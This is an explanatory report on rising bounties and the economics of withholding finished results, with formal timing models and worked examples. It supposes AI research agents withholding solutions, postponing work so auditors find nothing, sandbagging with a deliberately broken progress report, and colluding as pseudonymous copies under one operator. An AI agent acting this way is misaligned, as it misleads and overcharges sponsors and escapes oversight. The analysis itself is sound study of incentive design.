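# Rising rewards and the strategic withholding of finished results by researchers and AI agents

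## What a rising reward is and why anyone offers one

A rising reward is a bounty, prize or bonus that grows over time until someone claims it. Sponsors, the people or organisations that offer and pay these rewards, have used them to buy mathematical proofs and reports of programming errors. Economists and computer scientists have also proposed them for vaccines and security flaws. A holder is anyone who has a solution but has not reported it. A holder can be a person, a firm or an AI research agent, which is an AI system that carries out research tasks over many steps with little human direction.

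Suppose a sponsor posts a bounty of $10,000 for a faster way to do some computation, and adds $1,000 every week until somebody submits a working method. An AI research agent finds one in the first week. If the agent reports it at once, the sponsor pays $10,000. If it waits ten weeks and nobody else reports first, the sponsor pays $20,000 for the same method. The agent does no further work in those ten weeks. The sponsor goes without a method that already exists, and other researchers may spend the time looking for it.

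Withholding means delaying the report of a finished result in order to gain by the delay. A mathematician who spends six months checking a proof before publishing it is not withholding it in this sense, because the purpose of the delay is to avoid mistakes. The sponsor cannot easily object to withholding, because the result is a private success, which only the researcher or AI agent who achieved it can see until they choose to prove it. Until then, the sponsor cannot tell whether nobody is able to claim the bounty or somebody is choosing not to.

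Given this obvious drawback, why wouldn't a sponsor offer $20,000 from the start, or keep the reward fixed at $10,000?

### Why sponsors let a reward grow

The sponsor usually does not know what a solution costs. A fixed reward may therefore be too low to attract anyone or higher than it needs to be, and overpaying adds up for a sponsor who buys many solutions. A reward that starts low and rises should stop near the lowest price at which someone is willing to deliver, so the sponsor gets the solution and also learns that price.

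Stuart Schechter, a computer scientist then at Harvard, made this argument for software security in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002). He complains that buyers cannot tell secure software from insecure software, so companies have little reason to make it secure. He proposes measuring a system's "cost to break", which is the lowest expected cost, for anyone, of discovering and exploiting a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can use). A company can measure this with a standing reward. If it pays $1,000 for every new flaw, repairs each one, and then stops receiving reports, it can claim that its product costs at least $1,000 to break. The security firm RSA had already done something similar, offering up to $200,000 to anyone who broke the keys in its encryption system.

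With a fixed reward, however, the company has to guess the amount, and if it guesses above the true cost, it overpays for what may be many flaws. Schechter therefore proposed raising the reward over time and inviting the public to test the product. Competition is supposed to keep testers from holding out forever. Suppose one tester can find a flaw with $300 worth of effort, and the next cheapest tester needs $500 worth. Once the reward reaches $300, the first tester can claim it without a loss. That tester would like to wait for more, but once the reward passes $500, the second tester has a reason to find the flaw too. So the company pays between $300 and $500, rather than the $1,000 it might have guessed for a fixed reward. A companion paper, *How to Buy Better Testing* (Schechter, 2002), relies on the same competition to give testers a fair price, and treats that price as the measure of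 the product's quality.

This argument is good on money but much weaker on time. If the reward grows by $1 a day, it takes 200 days to climb from $300 to $500, and the tester with lower costs may hold the finished result that whole time. The argument also depends on a second tester having costs not far above the first one's. If one researcher is far ahead of the rest, little prevents a long wait.

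Rising rewards have also been suggested for vaccines. Kremer (2000), in *Creating Markets for New Vaccines Part II*, considers a programme in which donors promise to buy vaccines for developing countries if somebody develops them. Kremer suggests that the programme could start with a modest price and raise it if that proved too low to spur research. Donors would spend nothing until a vaccine existed. The reasoning is the same as Schechter's: nobody knows the right price, so the buyer starts low and concludes that the price is too low if no supplier comes forward. But a supplier may also hold back because it expects the next increase.

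### Schechter's vulnerability market

The fullest statement of the rules comes from a critic. Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, reviews Schechter's market before recasting it as a type of auction. In the slides for the talk, Ozment gives the reward as a simple formula, which in slightly different letters is

R = R₀ + g·t

Here R₀ is the minimum reward, g is the amount the reward grows per unit of time, and t is the time since anyone last claimed it. When a tester reports a flaw and a trusted third party verifies it, the company pays the current reward, R, and the reward drops back to R₀. If several testers report the same flaw, the company pays only the first.

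The company can pay a fraction of R for less serious flaws. In Ozment's illustration, a flaw that gives a remote attacker full control of a machine earns all of R, a less important security flaw earns four-fifths, and a blemish in the user interface earns a tenth. Any of these reports resets the reward. The third party also keeps testers anonymous and prevents the company from refusing payment by falsely claiming that someone else had already reported the flaw. Each report must include a program that demonstrates the flaw, so that it can be checked quickly.

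Ozment works through a hypothetical company that sets the minimum at $100 and lets the reward grow by $1 an hour. (Ozment writes "$1/day", but the sums only come out at the hourly rate.) After ten hours a tester reports a minor quality defect and collects a tenth of $110, which is $11. The reward returns to $100. Testing goes on for two months, testers report more defects, and then fourteen days pass without a report. The reward now stands at

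100 + (1 × 24 × 14) = $436.

The company takes the two weeks without a report as a sign that the easy flaws are gone, and puts the product on sale with a new minimum reward of $250. Later, after 32 days without a report, the reward has reached $1,018, and the company announces this in press releases.

A tester who found a serious flaw on the first day of a fortnight without reports could have received $124 for it at the end of that day, or $436 thirteen days later. Ozment acknowledges that testers may report at any time, and that waiting raises both the reward and the chance that another tester reports the same flaw first. Waiting also risks a reset, because a report of a different flaw would return the reward to $100.

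A company that uses this design accepts the delay in order to save money. According to Ozment, Schechter assumed that a software company wants to pay little for each flaw, to learn of flaws early, and to have the most obvious ones found first. The growing reward "maximizes value at the expense of speed". That may be sensible before a product goes on sale, when an unrepaired flaw can harm few users, but it is harder to defend once customers depend on the software.

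Withholding need not cost this sponsor much money. Because the reward resets, the growth accumulates only once, whoever collects it. By Ozment's budget formula, a company that receives v reports over a period T should expect to pay about g·T + v·R₀. For twenty reports over sixty days at the rates above, that is $1,440 of growth plus $2,000 in minimum payments, or $3,440, and the spacing of the reports makes almost no difference. In the opening example, by contrast, the sponsor wants one solution, and every week of delay adds $1,000 to the bill.

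Withholding damages the measurement in Schechter's market. The unclaimed reward is supposed to be a lower bound on the cost of breaking the product. Ozment concedes that it is only an approximation, since it also includes transaction costs and risk, but a tester who withholds a flaw is a worse problem than either. If a tester found a flaw on the third day for $50 worth of effort and is waiting to report it, the $1,018 in the press release reflects how long that tester is prepared to wait and has very little to do with the cost of finding a flaw. There is no track record to show how often this would happen, because the company is imaginary and Ozment thought the scheme would need significant changes in business practice before anyone could run it.

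### Two rewards that did grow

Donald Knuth, the computer scientist who wrote the typesetting program TeX, pays people who find errors in it. In a 2001 lecture, which he later enclosed with a letter to the European Patent Office (Knuth, 2009), he explained that the payment began at $2.56 and doubled every year until it reached $327.68, after seven doublings. That final figure is the cap, the highest amount a rising reward can reach. The starting figure is a programmer's joke. Knuth pays the same sum for errors in his books, and his *Frequently Asked Questions* page explains that 256 pennies make one hexadecimal dollar. In a correction made in January 2014, listed in *Bugs in Computers & Typesetting* (2024), Knuth wrote that the finder's fee "has converged to $327.68".

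Unlike Schechter, Knuth raised his reward to show his confidence that no errors remained. In a preface from when the reward was $20.48, reproduced on the TrueTeX website, he promises to double it again in a year and adds, "you see, I really am confident!" Still, on paper, people had a strong incentive to wait. Someone who found an error when the reward was $2.56 and kept quiet about it for seven years would have received 128 times as much, and a return of 100 percent a year beats almost any other use of money.

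There is no sign that anyone did this, but the case is a poor test of whether people would. The sums were small, and the programmer behind TrueTeX, who received a cheque in 1989, had yet to meet anyone who had cashed one. The programmer's explanation is that the real reward was recognition from Knuth. Recognition goes to the first finder and does not double every year, so anyone who wants it has a reason to report at once. An AI agent that cared only about the payment would lack that reason, so the good behaviour of TeX users is weak evidence of how such an agent would behave.

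The billionaire Andrew Beal offered larger sums for settling a conjecture in number theory. It states that if Aˣ + Bʸ = Cᶻ, where all six numbers are positive whole numbers and the exponents are greater than 2, then A, B and C share a prime factor. ABC News' *Billionaire Offers $1 Million to Solve Math Problem* (2013) reports that the prize was $5,000 in 1997, $100,000 in 2000 and $1 million in 2013. The American Mathematical Society holds the money until it makes an award, according to its *Beal Prize* page. A mathematician who had a finished proof in 2000 and waited until 2013 would have earned the equivalent of about 19 percent a year. But the amount did not change for thirteen years before the last increase, and someone who cannot foresee an increase has much less reason to wait than someone who knows the schedule.

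The rise to $1 million also drew an objection. *Scrooge McDuck in Mathmagic Land* (2013), a post on the mathematics blog The Aperiodical, complains that Beal seemed to think one need only "find the market price of a solution and it will appear". This seems right as a limit on rising rewards in general. A rising reward can reveal the price of work that somebody knows how to do, such as checking a program for errors. If nobody knows how to prove a theorem, there may be no price to find, and the reward can rise for years without anyone withholding a proof.

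### What a holder has to weigh

Waiting lets the reward grow, but it also has two drawbacks. The theory of withholding is largely about how the growth compares with these drawbacks.

The discount rate, r, is the rate at which the holder values later money less than earlier money. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, $110 a year from now is worth the same to the holder as $100 today. A researcher with rent to pay may have a high discount rate, and a rich company a low one. The right rate for an AI agent is less obvious. If the payment goes to the firm that runs the agent, the firm's discount rate may apply. An agent whose task ends tonight, and which gets no credit for anything afterwards, has little reason to wait for next month's bounty.

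The rival-report rate, written λ (lambda), is the chance per unit of time that someone else reports the same result first. If λ is 2 percent a week, the holder has about a 2 percent chance of being beaten in any one week and roughly a 40 percent chance over half a year. A rival who finds the same result and also withholds it does the holder no harm until that rival reports it to claim the reward.

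Once a capped reward reaches its maximum, waiting no longer increases it, but the discounting and the risk from rivals continue. A holder who cares only about this reward should therefore report by then at the latest. For example, someone who had withheld a TeX error for the money would have had no reason to wait any longer once the fee reached its cap of $327.68.

### Withholding, postponed search and sandbagging

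A reward can also rise unclaimed because of postponed search, in which an agent that knows it could solve the problem delays the work itself. Schechter's low-cost tester, who watches the rising reward and a rival's costs, may be doing this. The sponsor sees no result in either case. But when the search is postponed, an auditor has no finished result to find in a notebook or a log, and a rule requiring researchers to disclose completed work would not affect the behaviour.

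Postponing the search can also save money. If an agent spends $300 on a search in week one and then waits, and a rival reports in week five, it loses the $300 as well as the opportunity, while an agent that had postponed the search would lose only the opportunity. But an agent with a finished result knows it has something to sell, and can report within minutes of hearing that a rival is close. Postponing therefore suits an agent that is very sure of its abilities and can work fast.

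Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by an AI model on a task it could do better. It concerns the quality of the work, whereas withholding and postponed search concern its timing, and it does not require a rising reward. For example, a model might do badly on a test of dangerous abilities because a good score would lead its developer to restrict it. An agent that solves a problem and reports its best solution ten weeks late has withheld the solution without sandbagging. An agent can also sandbag in order to withhold. In the opening example, the sponsor might ask for a progress report in week three, and the agent might submit a deliberately broken version of the method so that the bounty keeps growing.

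## When it pays a holder to wait

Suppose an AI research agent has a working method on the first day of the earlier bounty, which starts at $10,000 and grows by $1,000 a week. A rival has a 2 percent chance of reporting first in any week, and the agent values money 0.1 percent less for each week it has to wait. Holding the method back for a week raises the reward by $1,000, while the expected loss on the $10,000 the agent could already have had is about 2.1 percent, or $210, so waiting looks like a good deal.

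Waiting becomes less worthwhile as the reward grows. Each week still adds $1,000, but the expected loss rises from $420 a week when the reward is $20,000 to $840 a week when it is $40,000. A little below $48,000, the expected loss equals the weekly gain, and from then on the agent does better to report.

### The timing rule

A simple model makes this exact. Let B(t) be the reward at time t, and suppose the holder has the solution from time 0. The holder cares only about the expected value of the money, and only the first report earns anything. Rivals report whatever they find at once (in reality they may wait too, which changes the answer). The chance that no rival has reported by time t is then e^(−λt), and discounting shrinks money received at time t by a further factor of e^(−rt). A plan to report at time t is worth

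V(t) = B(t) · e^(−kt), where k = r + λ.

The slope of this function is

V′(t) = [B′(t) − k·B(t)] · e^(−kt),

where B′(t) is the amount the reward grows per unit of time. Waiting pays while the slope is positive, which means while

B′(t)/B(t) > k.

So the holder compares the reward's proportional growth with k, and reports when the growth has fallen to k.

Rivals and impatience affect the decision only through their sum, so a constant risk of losing the reward has the same effect as a higher discount rate. Forest economists get the same result for the best age to fell trees when there is a risk of fire. A chance that the sponsor cancels the reward would also add to k. To attract testers, Ozment wants the company to commit to a minimum duration or a minimum payout, with a third party holding the money. Testers need that protection, but it also gives them less reason to report early, because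 they no longer fear cancellation.

For a reward that grows by a fixed amount, B(t) = B₀ + g·t, the proportional growth is g/(B₀ + g·t). It falls as the reward rises, and it equals k at

t* = 1/k − B₀/g.

If this number is negative, the holder reports at once. Prompt reporting therefore requires g/B₀ to be at most k. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), a study of bug bounty programmes, describes the same kind of reward and says that researchers have an incentive to report early, "but not too early". The formula gives the time before which reporting is too early.

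At t* the reward is g/k, whatever its starting value, so the holder in effect has a target price. Ozment expected testers with valuable flaws to do something similar in a market where each report resets the reward, waiting for it to climb back before reporting. With resets, the exact target is somewhat below g/k, because somebody else's report of a different flaw can wipe out the growth. Ozment's own example gives testers a strong incentive to wait. A reward that starts at $100 and grows by $1 an hour grows by 24 percent of its starting value in a day, so a tester would report at once only if k were at least 24 percent a day.

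Ozment left a formal model of the bug auction to future work. The closest published analysis, *Researcher's Dilemma*, models scientists racing for priority (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, working paper 2013, journal version 2017). Two researchers each have a breakthrough in private and decide how long to develop the idea before publishing. The first to publish gets a payoff that depends on how long the idea has matured, and the other gets nothing. When breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate λ, each researcher waits until the payoff's growth rate, after discounting, has fallen to λ.

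In the working paper's example, a rival greatly shortens the wait before publishing. The example assumes a discount rate of 10 percent a year, research that grows in value by 5 percent a year, and a fixed cost of preparing it for publication. A researcher without a competitor would wait 13.86 years. If each of two competitors takes a year on average to make a breakthrough, the delay falls to 0.93 years.

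In the priority race, the extra time improves the scientist's paper, while the method in the bounty example is the same in week 30 as in week 1. Both researchers also always wait at least a little, because an undeveloped idea is worth nothing in the race. But a large enough starting bounty can remove the reason to wait altogether.

### The numbers for one bounty

In the example, B₀ is $10,000, g is $1,000 a week, r is 0.1 percent a week and λ is 2 percent a week. So k is 0.021, and

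t* = 1/0.021 − 10,000/1,000 = 47.6 − 10 = 37.6 weeks.

The holder plans to report when the reward reaches about $47,600. The chance that a rival reports first is 1 − e^(−0.02 × 37.6), or 53 percent, so the holder will probably get nothing. Even so, the plan is worth about $21,600 in today's money, compared with $10,000 for reporting at once.

The holder's delay hurts the sponsor. Because a rival sometimes ends the wait early, the sponsor waits (1 − e^(−λt*))/λ = 26.4 weeks on average, and the expected payment is about $36,400. The holder had the method on the first day and would have sold it for $10,000 if the reward had been fixed.

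The result depends heavily on the rival-report rate. The table keeps everything else the same.

| λ per week | Holder's planned wait | Reward at that date | Chance a rival reports first | Sponsor's average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80.9 weeks | $90,900 | 55% | 55.5 weeks |
| 2% | 37.6 weeks | $47,600 | 53% | 26.4 weeks |
| 5% | 9.6 weeks | $19,600 | 38% | 7.6 weeks |
| 10% | none | $10,000 | none | none |

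When the weekly risk from rivals is 10 percent, k is 10.1 percent, just above the reward's initial growth of 10 percent, so the holder reports at once. With no rivals, only the discount rate gives the holder a reason to stop waiting, and the holder would withhold the method for 990 weeks, or about 19 years, until the reward reached $1 million. Ozment recognized this danger. If two testers rarely find the same flaw, neither needs to fear competition, and a growing reward may be of no use.

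If λ is 2 percent, a sponsor could get a prompt report by slowing the reward's growth to no more than $210 a week. But the reward would then need almost 48 weeks to reach $20,000. If nobody can do the work for less than that, the sponsor will have a long wait for the work to begin.

### Percentage growth, steps and fixed rewards

When a reward grows by a constant percentage, its growth rate stays either above or below k, so the holder either waits for the cap or reports at once. Suppose the $10,000 bounty grew by 5 percent a week up to a cap of $50,000. A holder with a k of 2.1 percent would wait the full 33 weeks, while one with a k of 6 percent would not wait at all. Without a cap, the first holder would never have a reason to report, since waiting another week would always be worth more. This makes percentage growth risky when the sponsor has only a rough idea of λ. A small error about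 λ changes the delay somewhat under linear growth, but under percentage growth it can make the difference between no delay and the longest one possible.

Knuth's reward for reporting errors in TeX doubled once a year, so it grew by a fixed percentage in steps. Ignoring discounting, someone who had found an error should have waited for the next doubling if the chance of another reader reporting it before then was below one half.

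A fixed reward doesn't grow, so in this model a holder never gains by waiting for one. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) similarly concludes that an attacker with a secret way into a rival's computers should use it as soon as possible if the stakes never change. If the stakes vary, the decision depends partly on the secret's "Persistence", which is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker does not use it now. In one example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. An attacker whose secret has a Persistence of 10 percent should use it whatever the stakes, while one whose secret is certain to last should wait until the stakes are at least 4.

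The stakes in their model change at random, whereas a sponsor may announce in advance how a reward will rise. The holder of a bounty solution can also sell it only once, while an attacker may be able to use the same secret repeatedly. But in both cases, waiting makes sense only if the payoff may improve and the secret is likely to last.

### Postponing the search

Now suppose that the agent has not solved the problem but knows it can do so at any moment, for a cost c. To keep things simple, the search takes no time. A plan to do the work and report at time t is worth

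(B(t) − c) · e^(−kt),

and for a linear reward the best date is

t* = 1/k − B₀/g + c/g.

The agent starts work c/g later than a holder with a finished result would report. For c = $5,000 in the example, that is five weeks later, so the agent starts after 42.6 weeks, when the reward is about $52,600. The extra delay pays because the agent spends the $5,000 later, or not at all if a rival reports first. Its plan is worth about $19,500 today, compared with about $16,600 if it did the work on the first day and then withheld the result.

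Competition strong enough to stop a holder from withholding a finished result may not stop an agent from delaying work it hasn't started. At a λ of 10 percent a week, a holder reports at once, but an agent that still has to spend $5,000 waits 4.9 weeks before starting. The agent starts at once only if λ is at least g/(B₀ − c), which is 20 percent a week here.

Rearranging the formula shows what happens to the sponsor's hope of discovering the lowest price:

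t* = (c − B₀)/g + 1/k.

If the reward starts below the agent's cost, it takes a time of (c − B₀)/g to reach that cost. A sponsor who uses a rising reward accepts this delay, because waiting is how the sponsor finds the price. But the agent then waits a further 1/k, so the sponsor pays c + g/k. With a k of 2.1 percent and growth of $1,000 a week, the sponsor pays about $47,600 more than the agent's cost.

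An auditor will also struggle to prove that the agent postponed the search, because there is no finished result to find. An agent that spends those 42 weeks on other paid work looks like any busy researcher. Unless the agent has recorded its reasons for not starting, the auditor would have to show that it could have solved the problem earlier, which may require giving it the problem to solve.

### Why a more capable agent may wait longer

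With a linear reward, a sponsor may gain nothing when agents get better at research. The target price g/k does not depend on when the holder found the solution, so an agent that finishes in week 1 waits until week 37.6 to deliver it, the same week as an agent that finishes in week 30. The faster agent just withholds its solution for longer.

Lower costs help only a little. If the agent's cost falls from $5,000 to nothing, the 42.6-week delay before a postponed search shrinks by five weeks. Even that gain disappears if a rival's costs determine how long the agent can wait. Schechter relied on the second-cheapest tester to stop the cheapest one from holding out. Suppose the only rivals would have to spend $40,000 to solve the problem. They have no reason to try until the reward reaches $40,000 in week 30, so λ is zero until then and may jump afterwards. The strong agent can safely wait until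 just before week 30, whether its own cost is $5,000 or $500.

The larger effect comes through λ. An agent ahead of the field can solve problems that would take rivals years, and for those problems its k is little more than its discount rate. In the table, the planned wait rises from zero to more than a year and a half when the rate at which rivals solve the problem falls from 10 percent a week to 1 percent.

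The priority race model of Bobtcheff and colleagues supports only part of this. When one researcher has breakthroughs at a higher rate than the other, the faster one always develops ideas for longer before publishing. When both researchers become equally faster, both publish sooner. But a wider gap also makes the slower researcher publish sooner, for fear of being beaten, and under some conditions this pushes the faster one to hurry as well. In the bounty model, rivals already report at once, so they cannot respond to a stronger agent by reporting sooner.

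For AI agents, much would depend on who else can use the same system. If an agent runs on a model that anyone can rent, other people can run copies of it on the same bounty, and λ may be high. If only the developer can use the model, the agent may have no close rivals.

### What the model leaves out

The holder in the model knows λ, but a real holder has to guess it, and this uncertainty can lengthen the wait considerably. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, a review of how people value delayed rewards, describes Sozou's result that a decision-maker who does not know the rate at which a future reward may disappear should average the chance that it survives over the possible rates. This average falls more slowly with time than the exponential curve for a typical rate. For one distribution of beliefs, in which low rates are more likely than high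 ones and the mean rate is m, the chance that the reward survives until time t is 1/(1 + m·t).

With a mean of 2 percent a week in the bounty example, the holder's planned wait rises from 37.6 weeks to 171 weeks. The average estimate of the competition at the start is the same in both cases, but each week without a rival's report is evidence that there are few rivals, so the holder becomes more confident and keeps waiting.

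News can also raise the estimate. Bobtcheff and colleagues recall that Darwin spent years developing his theory of evolution and decided to publish a short sketch only when a parcel from Alfred Russel Wallace in 1858 showed that Wallace had "forestalled" him. A holder that expects λ to jump, perhaps because a stronger AI model is about to become public, should report just before the jump.

Risk aversion shortens the wait. Ozment assumes that testers are indifferent to risk because nothing suggests otherwise, which is weak support. If the holder in the example values money by its square root, so that $40,000 is worth only twice as much as $10,000, the wait falls from 37.6 weeks to 13.8. A lone researcher for whom the bounty is a year's income may value money this way. A firm whose AI agents hold a hundred separate results has less reason to be cautious, because it can expect its wins and losses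 to average out.

Recognition also shortens the wait if it goes to the first reporter and its value does not grow. Recognition worth $20,000 to the holder has the same effect as adding $20,000 to the starting reward, and brings the report forward by 20 weeks, to week 17.6. Ozment recommends that the company provide this recognition by publishing the tester's name or pseudonym when it releases the repair. But the formula would not hold if recognition also grew. A problem that stays open for years may become famous, which would give its solver a second reason to wait.

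Finally, V(t) includes only the holder's own gains and losses. If the faster computation would save the sponsor $2,000 a week, an average delay of 26.4 weeks costs the sponsor about $53,000 in lost savings, on top of the larger reward. In the first week, waiting brings the holder $1,000 of growth at an expected cost of $210, so a holder that counted the harm to others as a loss of at least $790 a week, well under the sponsor's $2,000 in lost savings, would report at once.

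## How rivals and collusion change the waiting time

The rule for a single holder treats the rival-report rate, λ, as a fixed number. That makes sense if rivals report immediately, but a rival who finds the method sees the same growing bounty and has the same reason to wait. If every agent that finds the method keeps it for thirty weeks, λ is zero for thirty weeks and nobody is under pressure to report, even though several agents may have the method by then. So a holder has to guess both whether a rival has the method and when that rival intends to report it.

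### A rising reward as an auction

Ozment approached the problem through auction theory. In a Dutch auction, the seller starts with a very high price and lowers it until a buyer accepts. Schechter's bounty for software flaws is a reverse Dutch auction, in which a single buyer, the software company, starts with a low price and raises it until a tester accepts.

Other auction formats would force testers to wait for the auction itself. A company could collect sealed offers only periodically, and open underbidding needs a pause after each offer so that others can respond. Ozment worries that a tester would use the interval to sell the flaw to criminals. A standing reward has no such interval, so anyone who buys a flaw on the black market can immediately sell it on to the company. This is a good argument about flaws that have already been sold, but it does not help with a tester who has told nobody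 and can safely let the reward grow.

The price a holder accepts for a flaw depends on rivals and patience, so it may not reflect what the flaw cost to find. In an auction for a bridge contract, a builder will refuse any price below the cost of building the bridge, because the work is still to be done, whereas a holder has already done the work. A tester who spent $300 finding a flaw and a user who stumbled on it would both rather have $50 than nothing, and if they face the same rivals and are equally patient, they should report on the same day. Ozment assumes that the value a tester puts on a flaw depends partly on the work of finding it, but also compares search costs to an entry fee, which testers pay whether or not they find anything. The entry fee is the better comparison for a finished result.

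The effort of searching still determines who takes part. Ozment, citing the economists Bulow and Klemperer, notes that one extra bidder can be worth more to an auctioneer than fine adjustments to the rules. Testers have to learn a product before they can find anything in it, so Ozment suggests a high reward in the first rounds to draw them in. Once they know the product, they have a reason to stay for later rounds with lower rewards.

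### Two agents who may both have the solution

The following game, devised for this report and not taken from the literature, illustrates how much competition it takes to stop withholding. Two agents are after the same bounty. Each independently has the solution at the start with probability q, and neither knows whether the other has it. The reward rises from a starting value S to a cap C. The first agent to report collects it, and they split it equally if they tie. Neither agent discounts future money.

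Suppose the rival reports at once whenever it has the solution. A holder who also reports at once gets S if the rival has nothing and S/2 if the rival has the solution too, which averages S(1 − q/2). A holder who waits gets nothing if the rival reports. But if the rival stays silent at the start, the holder knows it is alone and can wait for the cap, so waiting is worth (1 − q)C. Immediate reporting is therefore stable only if

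C/S ≤ (1 − q/2)/(1 − q).

When q = 0.5, the limit is 1.5, so each agent has a reason to delay reporting if the reward can grow by more than half.

Now suppose the cap is ten times the starting reward and q is still 0.5. A holder who waits for the cap collects it whenever the rival has no result, which happens half the time, so waiting is worth at least five times the starting reward on average. No holder should accept less, so nobody reports until the reward reaches that level.

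Waiting for the cap isn't stable for both agents either. Each holder would then get 7.5 times the starting reward on average, but could get almost ten times by reporting a moment earlier. A rival can do the same with any date it can predict, so the agents have to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its plan alone, holders pick their dates at random over the period when the reward climbs from five to ten times its starting value. Every date in that period gives them the same expected reward.

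For a bounty that starts at $10,000 and grows by $1,000 a week to a cap of $100,000, this means that no agent reports a solution before week 40. When at least one agent has the solution, the sponsor waits almost 57 weeks on average and pays about $66,700.

Extra rivals shorten the wait a great deal. A holder facing three such rivals would be alone only one time in eight, so the lowest acceptable reward falls to 1.25 times the starting reward, or $12,500. The average wait falls to under 17 weeks. With five rivals, every holder reports at once.

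But those rivals also have to find the search worthwhile. Before knowing whether it will succeed, an agent can expect to earn $25,000 with one rival, $6,250 with three, and only about $1,640 with five. If a search costs $5,000, four agents would be willing to compete but six would not. There may never be enough rivals to make reporting prompt, because prompt reporting leaves too little money to pay for the searches.

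With two agents, a fixed reward of about $66,700 would do better than the rising one, whose growth only adds delay. The sponsor would pay the same on average and each agent would still expect to earn $25,000, but a holder would report on the first day. In practice, the sponsor would have to guess the fixed amount.

### Agreements to wait

Agents can earn even more if they stop competing. Ozment suggests that testers might "agree not to submit reports until the price reached some minimum". In the two-agent game, partners who pool their results and always wait for the cap raise their combined expected income from $50,000 to $75,000. Four agents would raise theirs from $25,000 to almost $94,000. An agreement is therefore more valuable when there are more competitors, but there are also more members who might break it. Any member with the solution can report alone and keep the whole payment,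 so the group needs some way to detect and punish defectors.

Ozment's remedies are meant to deprive the group of that ability. The company should keep the number of testers secret, so that no group can be sure it includes everybody. It should let testers stay anonymous, so that it is hard to identify a defector and retaliate in later rounds. It should even be wary of giving testers an official newsgroup, because they could use it to arrange prices as well as exchange advice.

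A tester who knew that the field was small might be keener to join, so the company may publish an approximate count when there are few testers instead of keeping the number completely secret. To get that count, it can reward testers for registering with the trusted third party, for example by charging a lower submission fee to anyone who registered at least three months earlier. People who find a flaw by chance can still report it without registering. Ozment concedes that these measures do not fully prevent collusion. They also do little to stop one of the company's own engineers from planting flaws for an outside tester to report.

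By Ozment's budget formula, a reward that resets after each report costs the company about the same however long a cartel waits. If the bounty is for a single solution, the company also pays more the longer the cartel waits.

The sponsor may cheat too, by having a proxy report a planted flaw when the reward gets large. This would reset the reward to its minimum, but Ozment doubts that it would save much, because testers holding out for a particular price would wait for the reward to reach it again.

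Anonymity can hide a lack of competition among AI agents. Copies of one model under one operator don't compete with each other, because the operator collects the reward whichever copy reports. A sponsor might see twenty pseudonymous testers and expect them to compete, when all twenty belong to the same firm. Unlike a human cartel, this group doesn't risk a member defecting. To measure competition, the sponsor would therefore have to count operators rather than agents, which is difficult to do with the anonymity that Ozment recommends.

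Copies of the same model under competing operators are real rivals, and they are unusually dangerous because if one copy has solved the problem, others given the same task probably have too. Suppose a holder puts the chance that its one rival has the solution at 95 percent. The limit on C/S is then 10.5, so the holder would still report immediately even if the cap were ten times the starting reward.

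### Rivals who find the solution later

In the two-agent game, any agent that has a solution has it from the start. In most research, rivals can also succeed later. The priority race model of Bobtcheff and colleagues allows for this and offers some support for a fixed λ. If breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate and every researcher holds an idea for the same length of time before publishing, then reports arrive at the same constant rate after that delay.

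This works because each researcher's payoff depends on the time since his or her own breakthrough. The size of a bounty depends instead on the calendar date, so an agent that finds the method in week 30 can claim as much as one that has had it since week 1. Bobtcheff and colleagues describe an earlier model by Bobtcheff and Mariotti in which a player who arrives late is likewise at no disadvantage to one who arrived early and waited.

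Another original calculation applies the same change to the weekly bounty from the single-holder model. The uncapped reward and the discount rate stay the same, but two agents now each have a 2 percent chance per week of finding the method, and both can withhold it. The single-holder rule is to report at t* = 37.6 weeks. If both agents followed it, each would face a 53 percent chance that the rival was about to report too, so each would do better to report slightly earlier.

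This undercutting has a limit. Let t₀ be the earliest date at which anyone reports. A holder who reports then is certain to be first. A holder who waits until t* is paid only if the rival has found nothing by that time. In equilibrium these two plans are worth the same, so

B(t₀) · e^(−r·t₀) = B(t*) · e^(−(r + λ)·t*).

Nobody reports until just before week 12, when the reward is about $21,900. Those who have the method then report at random times, at a rate that exactly cancels the benefit of further growth in the reward. By week 37.6, everyone who has the method has reported it, and anyone who finds it after that reports at once.

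The holder's plan is still worth about $21,600 today, the same as when rivals reported immediately. So the fixed rate gives the right value for withholding but the wrong timing. It predicts a 21 percent chance that a rival reports in the first 12 weeks, but no rival would report then. It also predicts that the holder would wait until week 37.6, although the holder would often report earlier.

### Why secrecy lengthens the wait

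In all these cases, agents wait partly because they cannot tell whether they have a rival. Bobtcheff and colleagues point out that if both researchers knew that both had made the breakthrough, neither would delay. The same holds in the two-agent game. As q approaches 1, the limit on C/S rises without bound, so both agents report immediately however high the cap is.

In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) model two firms that pay a continuing cost to do research. Improvements arrive at random times, vary in size, and remain secret until one firm files for a patent. Filing first is always better than filing second. In the equilibrium they analyse, a firm files once the value of its innovation passes a threshold that falls over time.

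The threshold falls because a firm that hears nothing has less and less reason to feel safe. Its rival has not filed, so the rival's innovation must still be below the threshold, but after years of work it is probably not far below. A holder who is unsure of λ has more reason to feel safe as time passes, because each quiet week is evidence that there are few capable rivals. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, firms know how fast their rival works but not how far it has got. A real holder is usually unsure of both, so theory alone does not settle whether silence should make it more patient or less.

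If the firms could see each other's progress, they would file sooner. Each would be willing to file a less valuable innovation for fear of being second, which would make the other willing to file an even less valuable one. Hopenhayn and Squintani compare this to the centipede game, where two players take turns choosing whether to add a dollar to the other's account or take the money in their own and end the game. In theory, the first player ends it immediately. When progress is secret, the same process happens only gradually, because neither firm knows how close the other is to filing.

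They also consider a team that shares its information and maximises its joint payoff. When each firm's progress affects only its own payoff, the team waits longer than the competing firms do. The wait is then shortest with open competition, longer with secret competition, and longest with collusion. This suggests that a sponsor could get reports sooner if there were credible news about who is close to a solution. Holders of finished results would have a strong reason to keep such news secret.

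Hopenhayn and Squintani find that stronger patents, which let inventors keep more of an innovation's value, can delay filing when research is costly enough compared with developing the innovation. A stronger patent raises the value of what the firm already has, but it also raises the value of the next improvement, which gives the firm a reason to keep researching before it files. A finished bounty solution has no next improvement, but a larger reward still may not lead its holder to submit it sooner. If a sponsor doubles both the starting reward and its weekly growth, a single holder waits just as long, because the waiting time depends on the ratio between the two.

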